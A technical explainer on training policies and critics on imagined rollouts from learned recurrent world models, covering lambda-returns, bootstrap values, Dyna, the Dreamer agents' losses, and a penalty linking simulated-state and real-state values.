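# Training policies and value functions on imagined rollouts from a learned recurrent model, and keeping the value at the rollout's end consistent with real states

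## Background: returns, values and learned models

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to generate imagined rollouts, which are sequences of simulated actions and outcomes. It trains on these much as it would on real experience. Each rollout stops after a fixed number of steps, called its horizon, and the agent uses a predicted value in place of all the reward that would have come later. Training depends heavily on this value, which the agent computes from a simulated state rather than an observed one.

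A robot that learns only by acting needs a great many real attempts, which are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Training on simulated attempts is appealing because they require only computing time.

### Rewards, returns and values

The environment is everything outside the agent. At each time step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) defines this formally in the standard way, as a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ that give the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The agent draws its actions from a policy $\pi(a\mid s)$, which gives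 the probability of each action in each state and is nowadays usually a neural network.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the discounted sum of all future rewards:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the third reward in this sum counts for 0.81 of its face value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to exactly 10. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows its policy:

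$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

The agent has to learn an estimate V of this function. The network that computes V is called the value function or critic.

How does it learn one? The obvious way is to wait until the episode ends (the game is over, the robot has left the maze), add up the discounted rewards, and move V(s) towards the total. The alternative is to add up only the next n rewards and let the critic's own estimate supply the rest. That gives the n-step return:

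$$G_t^{(n)} = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

The V in the last term is the bootstrap value. Suppose γ = 0.9, the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and the critic's estimate for the state after them is 5. The three-step return is then

$$1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 2 + 0.729 \times 5 = 1 + 0 + 1.62 + 3.645 = 6.265$$

If the critic's estimate for the starting state was 6, training moves it up towards 6.265. More than half of this target comes from the critic's estimate for the last state. If that state's true value were 4 instead of the estimated 5, the target would be 0.729 too high. The bootstrap term disappears only when the episode ends within the n steps, because there are then no later rewards to estimate.

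Which n to use is a matter of judgement, and the lambda-return avoids the choice by averaging over all of them. For a rollout of horizon H, with a parameter λ between 0 and 1,

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{H-1}\lambda^{n-1}G_t^{(n)} + \lambda^{H-1}G_t^{(H)}$$

The weights add up to one. At λ = 0 only the one-step return remains, and at λ = 1 only the longest return remains. In the example, suppose the critic estimates the values of the two intermediate states as 5 and 6. The one-step return is then 5.5 and the two-step return is 5.86. With λ = 0.5, the three returns get weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the lambda-return is about 5.78.

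Programs compute this backwards from the end of the rollout, through the equivalent rule

$$G_t^{\lambda} = r_{t+1} + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right]$$

with the bootstrap value as the starting point. So, unless λ is 0, an error in that value gets into the target of every step before it, though it shrinks by a factor of γλ with each step back.

### Training one estimate on another

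Bootstrapping uses an estimate as part of the target for another estimate. Without the n observed rewards, this would be circular. If V is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, the expected n-step return is wrong by at most $\gamma^n \varepsilon$. In the three-step example, a maximum error of 1 shrinks to at most 0.729, and repeated updates can reduce it further. But this guarantee assumes that the rewards and the final state come from the real environment. A learned model that gets either of them wrong adds its own error, which the guarantee does not limit.

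The full return has high variance because it depends on every chance event between now and the end of the episode. Two visits to the same state may produce totals of 2 and 40, so the agent needs many visits before the average settles. Bootstrapping reduces this variance by replacing the later rewards with the critic's estimate, but it introduces bias. If the estimate is wrong, it is wrong in the same direction on every visit, and the error remains until the critic improves, however many visits are averaged. A larger n reduces this bias but increases the variance, and in small test problems the agent usually learns fastest with an intermediate n.

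Imagined rollouts change this tradeoff between bias and noise. Simulated samples are easy to generate in large numbers, so noise matters less. But each extra step can add model error, so lengthening the rollout to reduce bias from a bad bootstrap value can introduce bias from the model instead.

The critic also serves to train the policy. Write θ for the policy's adjustable parameters and J for the expected return. The policy gradient, the direction in which to change θ so as to raise J, is approximately

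$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\left(G_t - V(s_t)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. The subtracted V(s) is the baseline, which makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction. In practice $G_t$ is usually an n-step return or a lambda-return, so the critic enters this formula both as the baseline and at the end of the return. Critic errors are riskier at the end of the return, because if the critic overrates the states that an action leads to, the update makes that action more likely even if its real return is low.

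### Agent state and simulation state

So far the agent has known the state of its environment. Usually it does not. A single video frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, and a robot's camera shows one room of the house. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation with a hidden environment state that produces, at each step, an observation $y_t$ such as an image and a reward. The agent keeps a running summary of what it has observed and done:

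$$s_{t+1} = \mathrm{RNN}_s(s_t, a_t, y_{t+1})$$

A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes its own previous output as part of its next input, so it can carry information forward. The summary it carries is the agent state, which replaces s in all the formulas above as the input to both the policy and the critic. For example, if the ball was further left one frame ago, the agent state can include that the ball is moving right.

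The learned model needs a memory for the same reason. Predicting every pixel of the future is rarely worthwhile, so many models work with a latent state, a short list of numbers that keeps only what matters in an observation. Oh describes the usual parts of such a model. A recurrent update incorporates the previous latent state and action into the model's memory. An encoder infers the current latent state from that memory and the new observation, while a latent dynamics model predicts the same latent state from the memory alone. A decoder turns latent states back into observations, which helps in training the model and inspecting what it has learned.

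A model used to train a policy must also predict the reward at each step and whether the episode has ended. It doesn't need to generate images because, as Rezende and colleagues point out, a policy-gradient update uses only action probabilities, values, rewards and episode ends.

While the agent is acting for real, each new observation passes through the encoder and corrects the latent state. In an imagined rollout there is nothing to encode, and the prediction of the latent dynamics model takes the encoder's place. Oh uses one symbol for the recurrent memory in both situations. Rezende and colleagues use two, and the distinction is worth having. Their simulation state h starts from the agent state and the first action, and in the plainest design it then rolls forward on actions alone:

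$$h_1 = g(s_0, a_0), \qquad h_{t+1} = \mathrm{RNN}_h(h_t, a_t)$$

Here g is a learned function that sets up the simulation. Everything h contains about this particular episode came through $s_0$. For example, if the simulation starts when a robot is about to open a door, the robot's agent state after the door opens can include what is in the room, while the simulation state for the same moment can include only what rooms behind such doors have tended to contain. Some models generate observations and feed them back into their own memory, but those observations are samples from the model, so they add no outside information.

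### Dyna, and the value at the end of a rollout

Learning from a model's output is a much older idea than latent states. In *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1990) presented Dyna, a design for agents that simultaneously learn by trial and error, learn a world model, and use that model to plan. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* briefly summarizes the results and describes this loop.

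The program decides whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical. It picks a state (the current one, if the experience is real) and draws an action from the policy. The world or the model then supplies a reward r and a next state y. After a real experience, the program updates the model. After both real and hypothetical experiences, it moves the value of the starting state towards the one-step return, which is r plus the discounted value of y, and strengthens or weakens the action according to the error.

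Sutton tested practice in a model on a maze of 6 by 9 cells, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and averaged the results over 100 runs. For every real step, the program took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps in the model. With 100, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal. With none, each trip added about one step to what the policy had learned, because the effect of the reward spread back from the goal one cell at a time. With practice in the model, that effect spread most of the way back to the start during the second trip.

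Another experiment in the same work showed that planning can miss a better route when the learned model is out of date. Sutton let three versions of Dyna learn the long way round, then opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time found the shortcut. The other two versions' learned models did not include the new path, so taking ten hypothetical steps for every real one could not reveal it. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes learned models as "ofttimes incorrect" in its abstract.

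Sutton acknowledged that the problems in these experiments were small enough for tables and that the program always knew the true state of the world. He considered these limits of the experiments, not of the architecture. That seems right about the loop, but knowing the state made it easy to keep values consistent between predicted and real states, which later became hard. When Dyna's model predicts that the agent will land in a cell, the agent looks up that cell's value in the same table it uses when it is really there. The model may predict the wrong cell, but if it predicts the right one, the value is the same as for the real state, and the next real visit corrects that shared entry.

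In a recurrent model, however, the agent state $s_T$ and the simulation state $h_T$ at step T are vectors from different computations, and they generally differ even when they describe the same moment. Dyna also simulated only single steps. Agents that roll a recurrent model forward for many steps, such as the Dreamer family, have to stop somewhere because errors compound with each step. At the stopping point they need a value, which they can compute only from $h_T$, a state that no observation has confirmed. There are no later simulated rewards to check that value against. Rezende and colleagues' penalty is meant to keep it consistent with real states.

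The bootstrap value at the end of a rollout can make up most of the target. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the reward is 1 at every step, the true value of every state is 100. The rewards in a 15-step rollout contribute about 14 of that, and the discounted bootstrap value contributes the other 86.

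## How a policy and a value function are trained on imagined rollouts

The Dreamer agents are the standard example of training on imagined rollouts, and much later work reuses their equations. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version for control tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to video games as DreamerV2. DreamerV3 followed in 2023, and *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) described a revised form that runs with the same settings on more than 150 tasks. Every version has a recurrent model, a critic, and a policy, which the papers call the actor.

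### One training cycle

The agent starts with a few episodes of random actions and stores them in its replay buffer. From then on it alternates between training and acting. It makes a number of updates to its networks, plays another real episode with the latest policy, and adds the new data to the buffer. In the first version, one update goes like this:

1. Draw sequences of consecutive real observations, actions and rewards from the buffer.
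2. Run the model over each sequence to infer an agent state at every time step, and adjust the model so that it predicts the sequence better.
3. From each inferred state, roll the model forward for a fixed number of steps, with the current policy choosing the actions.
4. Predict a reward and a value at every imagined step, and compute the lambda-returns.
5. Move the critic towards those returns, and change the policy so as to raise them.

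The agent uses the recorded actions only to fit the model. In step 3, the current policy chooses new actions, so the returns estimate how much reward this policy would get, even if a much older policy collected the data. Every rollout starts from a state that the agent inferred from real observations and lasts only a few steps, which limits how far it can drift from situations the agent has encountered.

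DreamerV2 draws 50 sequences of 50 steps at a time, which gives 2,500 starting points, and rolls each one forward for 15 steps. Over a full run on an Atari game, Hafner and colleagues counted 468 billion imagined states, roughly 10,000 times the number of real inputs. DreamerV3 draws 16 sequences of 64 steps for each update, and on Atari it makes one update for every 128 frames of play. It also stores its latent states in the buffer, so the model has a memory of earlier steps when a replayed sequence begins in the middle of an episode.

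The same cycle works with other kinds of model. In *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer that predicts the next video frame piece by piece, but kept DreamerV2's training objectives for the policy and the critic.

### The recurrent state-space model

The model inside the first three Dreamer versions comes from an earlier agent, PlaNet, which *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced. It is called the recurrent state-space model, and it splits the latent state into two parts. The deterministic part, written $d_t$ below, is the output of a recurrent network. (The Dreamer papers call it $h_t$, a letter that already stands for the simulation state here.) The stochastic part $z_t$ is a random sample. With $y_t$ for the observation, the components are

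$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{recurrent update:} \quad & d_t = f(d_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{posterior:} \quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid d_t, y_t) \\
\text{prior:} \quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid d_t) \\
\text{reward:} \quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid d_t, z_t) \\
\text{continuation:} \quad & \hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid d_t, z_t) \\
\text{decoder:} \quad & \hat y_t \sim p(\hat y_t \mid d_t, z_t)
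\end{aligned}
$$

The posterior is the encoder from the background section, and the prior is the latent dynamics model. Both depend on the memory $d_t$, but only the posterior also depends on the new observation. The prior predicts the posterior without it. The agent state is $s_t = (d_t, z_t)$, with $z_t$ sampled from the posterior. The simulation state is $h_t = (d_t, \hat z_t)$, with $\hat z_t$ sampled from the prior. In a rollout, the next recurrent update uses $\hat z_t$ in place of $z_t$.

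The model combines a deterministic part and a stochastic part because either alone has a drawback. A purely deterministic model can predict only one future, even when several are possible, such as when a door could open onto different rooms. A purely stochastic model passes all its stored information through a random sample at each step and tends to lose it. In the PlaNet experiments, on six control tasks with camera images, both parts mattered on every task. The deterministic part let the model retain information over many steps, and the agent did not learn without the stochastic part. In DreamerV2 and later versions, the stochastic part $z_t$ consists of categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of classes. DreamerV2 has 32 variables with 32 classes each.

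The model's loss has three terms. A prediction loss improves the decoder, the reward predictor and the continuation predictor on real sequences. The other two bring the prior and the posterior together through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. In DreamerV3 they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\left(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\left[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid d_t, y_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid d_t)\,\right]\right) \\
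L_{\text{rep}} &= \max\left(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(z_t \mid d_t, y_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid d_t))\,\right]\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which treats whatever is inside the brackets as a constant during training. The dynamics loss $L_{\text{dyn}}$ therefore moves only the prior towards the posterior, and the representation loss $L_{\text{rep}}$ moves only the posterior towards the prior. DreamerV3 weights $L_{\text{dyn}}$ by 1 and $L_{\text{rep}}$ by 0.1.

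The KL loss between the posterior and the prior can fall in two ways. The prior can get better at predicting $z_t$, or $z_t$ can carry less information, which leaves less to predict. The loss gives more weight to training the prior because the prior is poor early in training, and pulling the posterior strongly towards it would discard information about the observation. DreamerV2 already used unequal weights, 0.8 for the prior and 0.2 for the posterior, a method called KL balancing. Hafner and colleagues tested it on 55 Atari games, where it did better than equal weights on 44 and worse on 6.

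The max in both formulas also guards against a $z_t$ that is perfectly predictable but contains no information about the observation. Once the divergence falls below 1 nat (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), the two losses no longer reduce it, and training can focus on improving the model's predictions.

### One critic for inferred and predicted states

Dreamer uses one critic for both simulated and real states, while some agents keep a separate value function for each. The critic takes the deterministic and stochastic parts of the state as input. A single critic is workable because the KL losses push the prior to produce samples like the posterior's, so the critic's inputs during imagination resemble its inputs from real data.

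A state sampled from the prior can differ from the posterior state at the same moment, and training should not force the two to match. Suppose half the doors in a building open on a room with a battery charger, and the critic gives a state with a charger a value of 10 and a state without one a value of 2. Once the robot has opened a real door, the posterior state has a value of 10 or 2. A well-trained prior samples a charger half the time, so the critic's average over many rollouts is 6, the same as its average over real doors. Any single rollout may contain the wrong room, but training a policy only requires the averages to agree.

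The averages agree only if the prior's probabilities are right, and the 1-nat threshold allows some error in them. Suppose the charger were the only unpredictable thing in $z_t$. If the prior gives a charger probability $p$, the divergence is $-\ln p$ when there is a charger and $-\ln(1-p)$ when there is none. Both are below 1 when $p$ is between about 0.37 and 0.63, so the KL losses are constant in that range and don't correct $p$. The critic's average over rollouts could then be anything from 4.9 to 7.1. When $z_t$ contains many unpredictable details, their divergences add up to more than the threshold, and the KL losses correct the prior again.

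A larger gap comes from the length of the rollout. In the loss, the memory $d_t$ always comes from a posterior sample at the previous step, so training checks the prior only one step beyond an inferred state. In a rollout, the model builds on its own samples from the second step onwards, and no term in Dreamer's loss compares the simulation state after 15 steps with the agent state at the same time. The PlaNet paper proposed one remedy, latent overshooting, which rewards agreement between one-step and multi-step predictions in the latent space. This does not ensure that the critic gives the predicted states the same value.

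### The return of an imagined rollout

The rollout starts at an agent state, so $h_0 = s_0$, and ends at $h_H$. Dreamer scores it with the lambda-return, and adds one factor to the formula for the case in which the episode ends early:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_{t+1} + \gamma\, \hat c_{t+1}\left[(1-\lambda)\,V(h_{t+1}) + \lambda\, G_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right], \qquad G_H^{\lambda} = V(h_H)$$

The factor $\hat c_{t+1}$ is the continuation probability, the model's estimate of how likely the episode is to continue after step $t+1$. The model learns it from real sequences, in which a continuation flag is 0 at terminal steps and 1 at all others.

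Without this factor, the agent would collect imagined rewards after the episode should have ended. If walking off a ledge ends the game but the model keeps predicting frames and rewards, the policy has little reason to avoid the ledge. Micheli and colleagues instead stop the rollout when their model predicts an end. The first two Dreamer versions also multiply each step's loss by the predicted probability that the episode has lasted that long, so steps that are unlikely to be reached count for less.

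Take the three-step example from the background section, with rewards of 1, 0 and 2, values of 5, 6 and 5 for the three imagined states, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. This time the model gives the episode only an even chance of continuing after the second step, so $\hat c_2 = 0.5$. The program works backwards:

$$
\begin{aligned}
G_3 &= V(h_3) = 5 \\
G_2 &= 2 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 5) = 6.5 \\
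G_1 &= 0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 6.5) \approx 2.81 \\
G_0 &= 1 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 2.81) \approx 4.52
\end{aligned}
$$

When the episode was certain to continue, the result was 5.78. The possible ending affects $G_0$ only through $G_1$, because $V(h_1)$ is still 5. If the critic has not yet learned that the episode may end one step ahead, the half of the target that comes from $V(h_1)$ is too high.

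The Dreamer papers number the reward and the continuation flag one step lower than this report does. They also differ from each other in which state's value they print inside the brackets. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the first DreamerV3 preprint, uses the next state's value, which a weighted average of n-step returns requires. The article by Hafner and colleagues in *Nature* uses the current state's value. Taken literally, that formula with λ = 0 would define a state's value in terms of itself, without using the value of the next state.

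With DreamerV3's settings of γ = 0.997, λ = 0.95 and 15 steps, the target depends heavily on the critic. If the episode is certain to continue, the last state's value has a weight of about 0.47 in the first state's target, and the fourteen values in between have a combined weight of about 0.50. So if the critic overrates every imagined state by 1, the target is about 0.97 too high, and using fifteen steps of reward removes only about 3% of the error.

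Estimating the rewards after the horizon is a hard task for a critic, but leaving the critic out is worse. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of the first Dreamer that only added up the imagined rewards within the horizon. Its final performance depended much more on the horizon length than that of the version with a critic.

### Training the critic

DreamerV2 fits the critic to these returns with a squared loss:

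$$L_{\text{critic}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(h_t) - \mathrm{sg}(G_t^{\lambda})\right)^2$$

The sum leaves out the last state, whose target would be its own value. The first term is for $h_0$, an agent state, and the others are for simulation states. So even on purely imagined data, the critic is trained on some states inferred from observations, though their targets are still imagined. DreamerV3 adds a smaller critic loss on replayed real data.

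The stop-gradient prevents training from changing the target $G_t^\lambda$ to match the critic's current prediction. The target contains the critic's values for later states, so without the stop-gradient, training could reduce the loss by changing those values. Suppose the critic gives the present state a value of 6 and the target is 8. The update should raise the 6, because information about reward should flow backwards in time. Without the stop-gradient, part of the update would lower the value of the later state, even if that value was correct.

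Returns can be below 1 in one task and in the thousands in another, and a squared loss produces very large updates when the targets are large. DreamerV3 therefore changed the critic to predict a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns, with exponentially growing gaps between them. The value is the probability-weighted average of these returns. A target that falls between two of them is split between them. For example, if the nearest returns are 2 and 4, a target of 2.5 becomes a weight of 0.75 on 2 and 0.25 on 4. The loss compares only probabilities, so the size of an update no longer depends on the size of the return. DreamerV3 also sets the critic's output weights to zero at the start of training. A randomly initialised critic can predict large values, and since those values enter the targets, it may take a long time to unlearn them.

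The critic's dependence on its own output creates a feedback loop that the stop-gradient does not remove. If an update happens to raise the values of many similar states at once, the next round of targets is higher too, which raises the values again. The usual protection is a second copy of the critic that changes more slowly. DreamerV2 computes its targets with a copy that it refreshes every 100 updates. DreamerV3 instead updates the copy a little each time, by the rule that PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives as

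$$\theta_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{slow}} + \tau\,\theta_{\text{critic}}$$

With τ = 0.02, the slow copy closes half of any gap in about 34 updates. Unlike in DreamerV2, the current critic supplies the values in the lambda-return, including the bootstrap value, and an extra loss term keeps its predictions close to the slow copy's. Both this arrangement and DreamerV2's damp sudden swings, but neither can correct an error that persists, because the slow copy is an average of past critics that learned from the same simulated states.

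### Two ways to improve the policy

The policy has to change so that the returns go up. Since the model, the critic and the policy are all neural networks, the most direct way is to differentiate through them. The return depends on the imagined states, which depend on earlier actions, which depend on the policy's parameters θ. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, write out the chain rule for this. In the present notation, with $f$ for the whole step from one simulation state to the next, it is

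$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{dh_{t+1}}{d\theta} &= \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{da_t}{d\theta} \\
\frac{da_t}{d\theta} &= \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh_t}{d\theta}
\end{aligned}
$$

Changing the policy's parameters θ changes each action directly and also changes the state in which the policy chooses its next action. The program computes both effects through the last step and multiplies them by the derivatives of the rewards and the final value.

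A random draw has no derivative, so gradients can't pass through it directly. For continuous actions, the first Dreamer draws the noise separately. It computes the action as $\tanh(\mu(h) + \sigma(h)\,\epsilon)$, where ε is the noise and μ and σ come from the policy network, so for any given ε the action is a smooth function of θ. This doesn't work for categorical samples, so the program uses a straight-through gradient for them. It uses the sampled class in the rollout, but computes the backward pass as if the class probabilities had been used instead, which makes the gradient biased.

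The other way is to use the policy-gradient formula from the background section, also called REINFORCE or the score-function estimator. It doesn't require derivatives of the model or the critic.

For example, suppose the state is a position on a line, the action is the distance moved, and the critic's value for position $x$ is $-(x-3)^2$, which is highest at 3. The agent is at 1 and its policy proposes a move of 1, which leads to 2. The derivative of the value at 2 is $-2 \times (2-3) = 2$, which is positive, so the policy should move further. REINFORCE instead compares sampled moves, say 1.2 and 0.8, which lead to values of −0.64 and −1.44. With a baseline of −1.04, the longer move is 0.4 better than expected and the shorter one 0.4 worse, so the update shifts probability towards the longer move.

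Both methods find the right direction here. But a robot may have twenty joints, and REINFORCE uses a single number to score all twenty movements and all the steps that follow, so it needs many samples to distinguish the movements that helped from those that didn't. Backpropagation gives a separate derivative for each joint from a single rollout, which is why its variance is low.

Backpropagating through the model has a weakness: it relies on the derivatives of the critic and the model, which can be inaccurate. The critic is trained to match the value, not its derivative, so it can be close to the right value everywhere while its derivative is badly wrong. The model has the same problem, and the chain rule multiplies its derivatives together over the whole rollout. REINFORCE does not use these derivatives, so it is insensitive to errors in them. It is also unbiased, but only with respect to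 the imagined returns.

### Which agents use which

The first Dreamer used only backpropagation. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV2 a loss that could mix REINFORCE and backpropagation gradients. They found that REINFORCE worked substantially better on Atari, where actions are discrete, while backpropagation was substantially better for continuous control. In an Atari test of a slightly earlier version that mixed both, removing REINFORCE made results worse on 44 of 55 games and better on 5. Removing backpropagation made them worse on 24 and better on 18. Hafner and colleagues suspected that backpropagation helped less on Atari because the straight-through gradients were biased.

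In the January 2023 preprint by Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV3 kept this division. The April 2024 revision of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* switched to REINFORCE for continuous actions as well, and the *Nature* article does the same. The reason for this second change is less clear, because the revision does not list it among the new features of DreamerV3, and the DreamerV2 results favored backpropagation over REINFORCE for continuous control. One plausible reason is that a single estimator suits an agent meant to use the same settings for every task. Another is that the latent states have been categorical since DreamerV2, so even with continuous actions every step of backpropagation passes through a biased approximation.

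REINFORCE is practical here because an agent that can run thousands of latent rollouts at once can average away much of the noise. Newer agents that keep DreamerV3's actor and critic training unchanged also use REINFORCE. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026), for example, changes only how the model learns its latent states.

Some robotics groups still train the policy by backpropagating through the learned model. In *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models*, Krinner, Aljalbout and colleagues (2025) did this with a Dreamer-type agent for racing drones, deliberately departing from DreamerV3. They argue that gradients through the model have lower variance, especially when the dynamics are smooth. A drone in free flight has much smoother dynamics than an Atari game, in which an enemy is either hit or not.

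Amigo and colleagues avoid REINFORCE mainly because it needs more samples than they can practically generate. They generate rollouts as images with a large diffusion model, so every simulated step takes a lot of computation. (They say Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, has the same problem.) Backpropagating through the diffusion model would also take too much computation, so they use the diffusion model to generate the trajectory and a small recurrent state-space model only to supply the derivatives.

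This also changes the state from which the critic computes the bootstrap value. After each step, an encoder turns the generated image into a latent state, which the critic evaluates. The small model predicts only one step ahead, so its errors do not accumulate along the rollout. The diffusion model's errors can still accumulate, and the critic's latent state still does not come from a real image. On a task where a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block into position, the method needed significantly fewer samples than PPO, a common algorithm that learns without derivatives of the dynamics.

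### Normalised returns and the entropy bonus

In its current form, DreamerV3's loss for the policy is

$$L_{\text{actor}} = -\sum_t \left[\mathrm{sg}\left(\frac{G_t^{\lambda} - V(h_t)}{\max(1, S)}\right)\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) + \eta\, \mathcal{H}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\right]\right]$$

The stop-gradient makes the fraction act only as a weight on the action's log-probability, so the policy can lower the loss only by changing how likely its actions are. The update also leaves the model and the critic unchanged. Otherwise, the easiest way to raise the return would be to make the model predict larger rewards.

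$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the policy always picks the same one. The bonus keeps the policy from becoming nearly deterministic too early. Without it, a policy that finds a small reward in its first few thousand rollouts could end up almost always choosing the actions that led to that reward. Because the same policy also collects the real data, the replay buffer would then contain too little about other actions for the model to learn their results.

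DreamerV3 weights the entropy bonus by η = 0.0003 in every task. This works only if returns are on a comparable scale, because so small a bonus would have almost no effect in a game with scores in the thousands. DreamerV3 therefore takes how much better or worse an action was than expected and divides it by S, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, smoothed over time. If S is 900, an action that was 90 better than expected enters the loss as 0.1.

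Hafner and colleagues compute S from percentiles instead of the smallest and largest return because a few unusually easy episodes would otherwise inflate the range and shrink all the other differences. They take the max with 1 to handle tasks with rare rewards. Before the agent has found any reward, all its returns are close to zero and differ only by the critic's errors. Dividing by that tiny spread would magnify the errors to the size of real differences, and the policy would learn to favor some actions strongly because of them. The limit keeps small returns small, so the entropy bonus outweighs them and the agent keeps exploring.

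The April 2024 revision tested such techniques by removing them one at a time on 14 tasks. Removing the model's KL objective reduced average performance the most, followed by removing return normalisation, and then the critic's and reward predictor's use of probabilities over a set of possible values. A given technique could be critical for some tasks and make no difference to others.

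## The penalty that ties the simulated value to the real-state value

Dreamer can use a single critic because the KL losses keep its agent states and simulation states similar. Rezende and colleagues used a model whose training does not make the two alike, so they gave each kind of state its own value function and added a penalty that pulls the simulated value towards the real-state value. They present the algorithm in an appendix as a proof of principle.

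### From recorded experience to a simulation

The algorithm starts from trajectories that the agent has already collected with a behaviour policy, which may be poor. The aim is to learn a better policy from simulations.

At each real step, the agent computes its state $s_t$, samples a variable $z_t$ from a distribution $m(z_t\mid s_t)$, and draws its action $a_t$ from a distribution that depends only on $z_t$. In the simplest version, $z_t$ is the action the agent intends to take, and the agent executes it except when it occasionally picks a random action to keep exploring. The agent stores $s_t$, $z_t$ and $a_t$ with the reward and any other outcomes.

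The model learns to retrace these trajectories from their first state:

$$h_1 = g(s_0, a_0), \qquad h_{t+1} = \mathrm{RNN}_h(h_t, z_t, a_t)$$

During this training, the update uses the recorded $z_t$ and $a_t$. The model learns to predict both $z_t$ and the outcomes $y_t$, including the reward, from each $h_t$ so that it can generate them later. Without $z$, the model would mix up the effects of an action with the information available to the behaviour policy when it chose that action.

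The improved policy has to work in the real world, so it must be a function of the agent state. Rezende and colleagues write it as $\pi(a\mid s)$, with a value function $V(s)$. After the first step, a simulation has no agent state, so it uses a second pair, $\pi_h(a\mid h,z)$ and $V_h(h,z)$. These functions need $z_t$ as a separate input because $h_t$ contains $z$ only up to the previous step.

A simulation then runs as follows:

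1. Take a recorded agent state $s_0$, compute $V(s_0)$, and draw the first action $a_0$ from $\pi(a\mid s_0)$.
2. Start the simulation state with $h_1 = g(s_0, a_0)$.
3. Predict the reward and whether the episode has ended, sample $z_t$ from $p(z_t\mid h_t)$, compute $V_h(h_t,z_t)$, draw $a_t$ from $\pi_h(a_t\mid h_t,z_t)$, and update h.
4. Repeat step 3 until the simulation reaches $h_T$, and use the value there as the bootstrap value.
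5. Compute the returns and update both policies and both value functions.

Rezende and colleagues describe the update in words, as a policy gradient with n-step returns. Its usual form is the one that Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used to train agents on Atari games and other tasks. Each step gets the longest return that the trajectory allows. The last step with an action gets a one-step return, the step before it a two-step return, and so on back to the start. For a simulation of T steps this gives

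$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\gamma^{k-1}\hat r_{t+k} + \gamma^{T-t}\,V_h(h_T, z_T), \qquad t = 0,\dots,T-1$$

Let $A_t$ be the return minus the value at the same step: $G_0 - V(s_0)$ at the start and $G_t - V_h(h_t,z_t)$ afterwards. The losses are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{policy}} &= -A_0 \log \pi(a_0\mid s_0) - \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} A_t \log \pi_h(a_t\mid h_t, z_t) \\
L_{\text{value}} &= \left(G_0 - V(s_0)\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(G_t - V_h(h_t,z_t)\right)^2
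\end{aligned}
$$

Training treats the returns as constants in both losses, and $A_t$ as a constant in the first.

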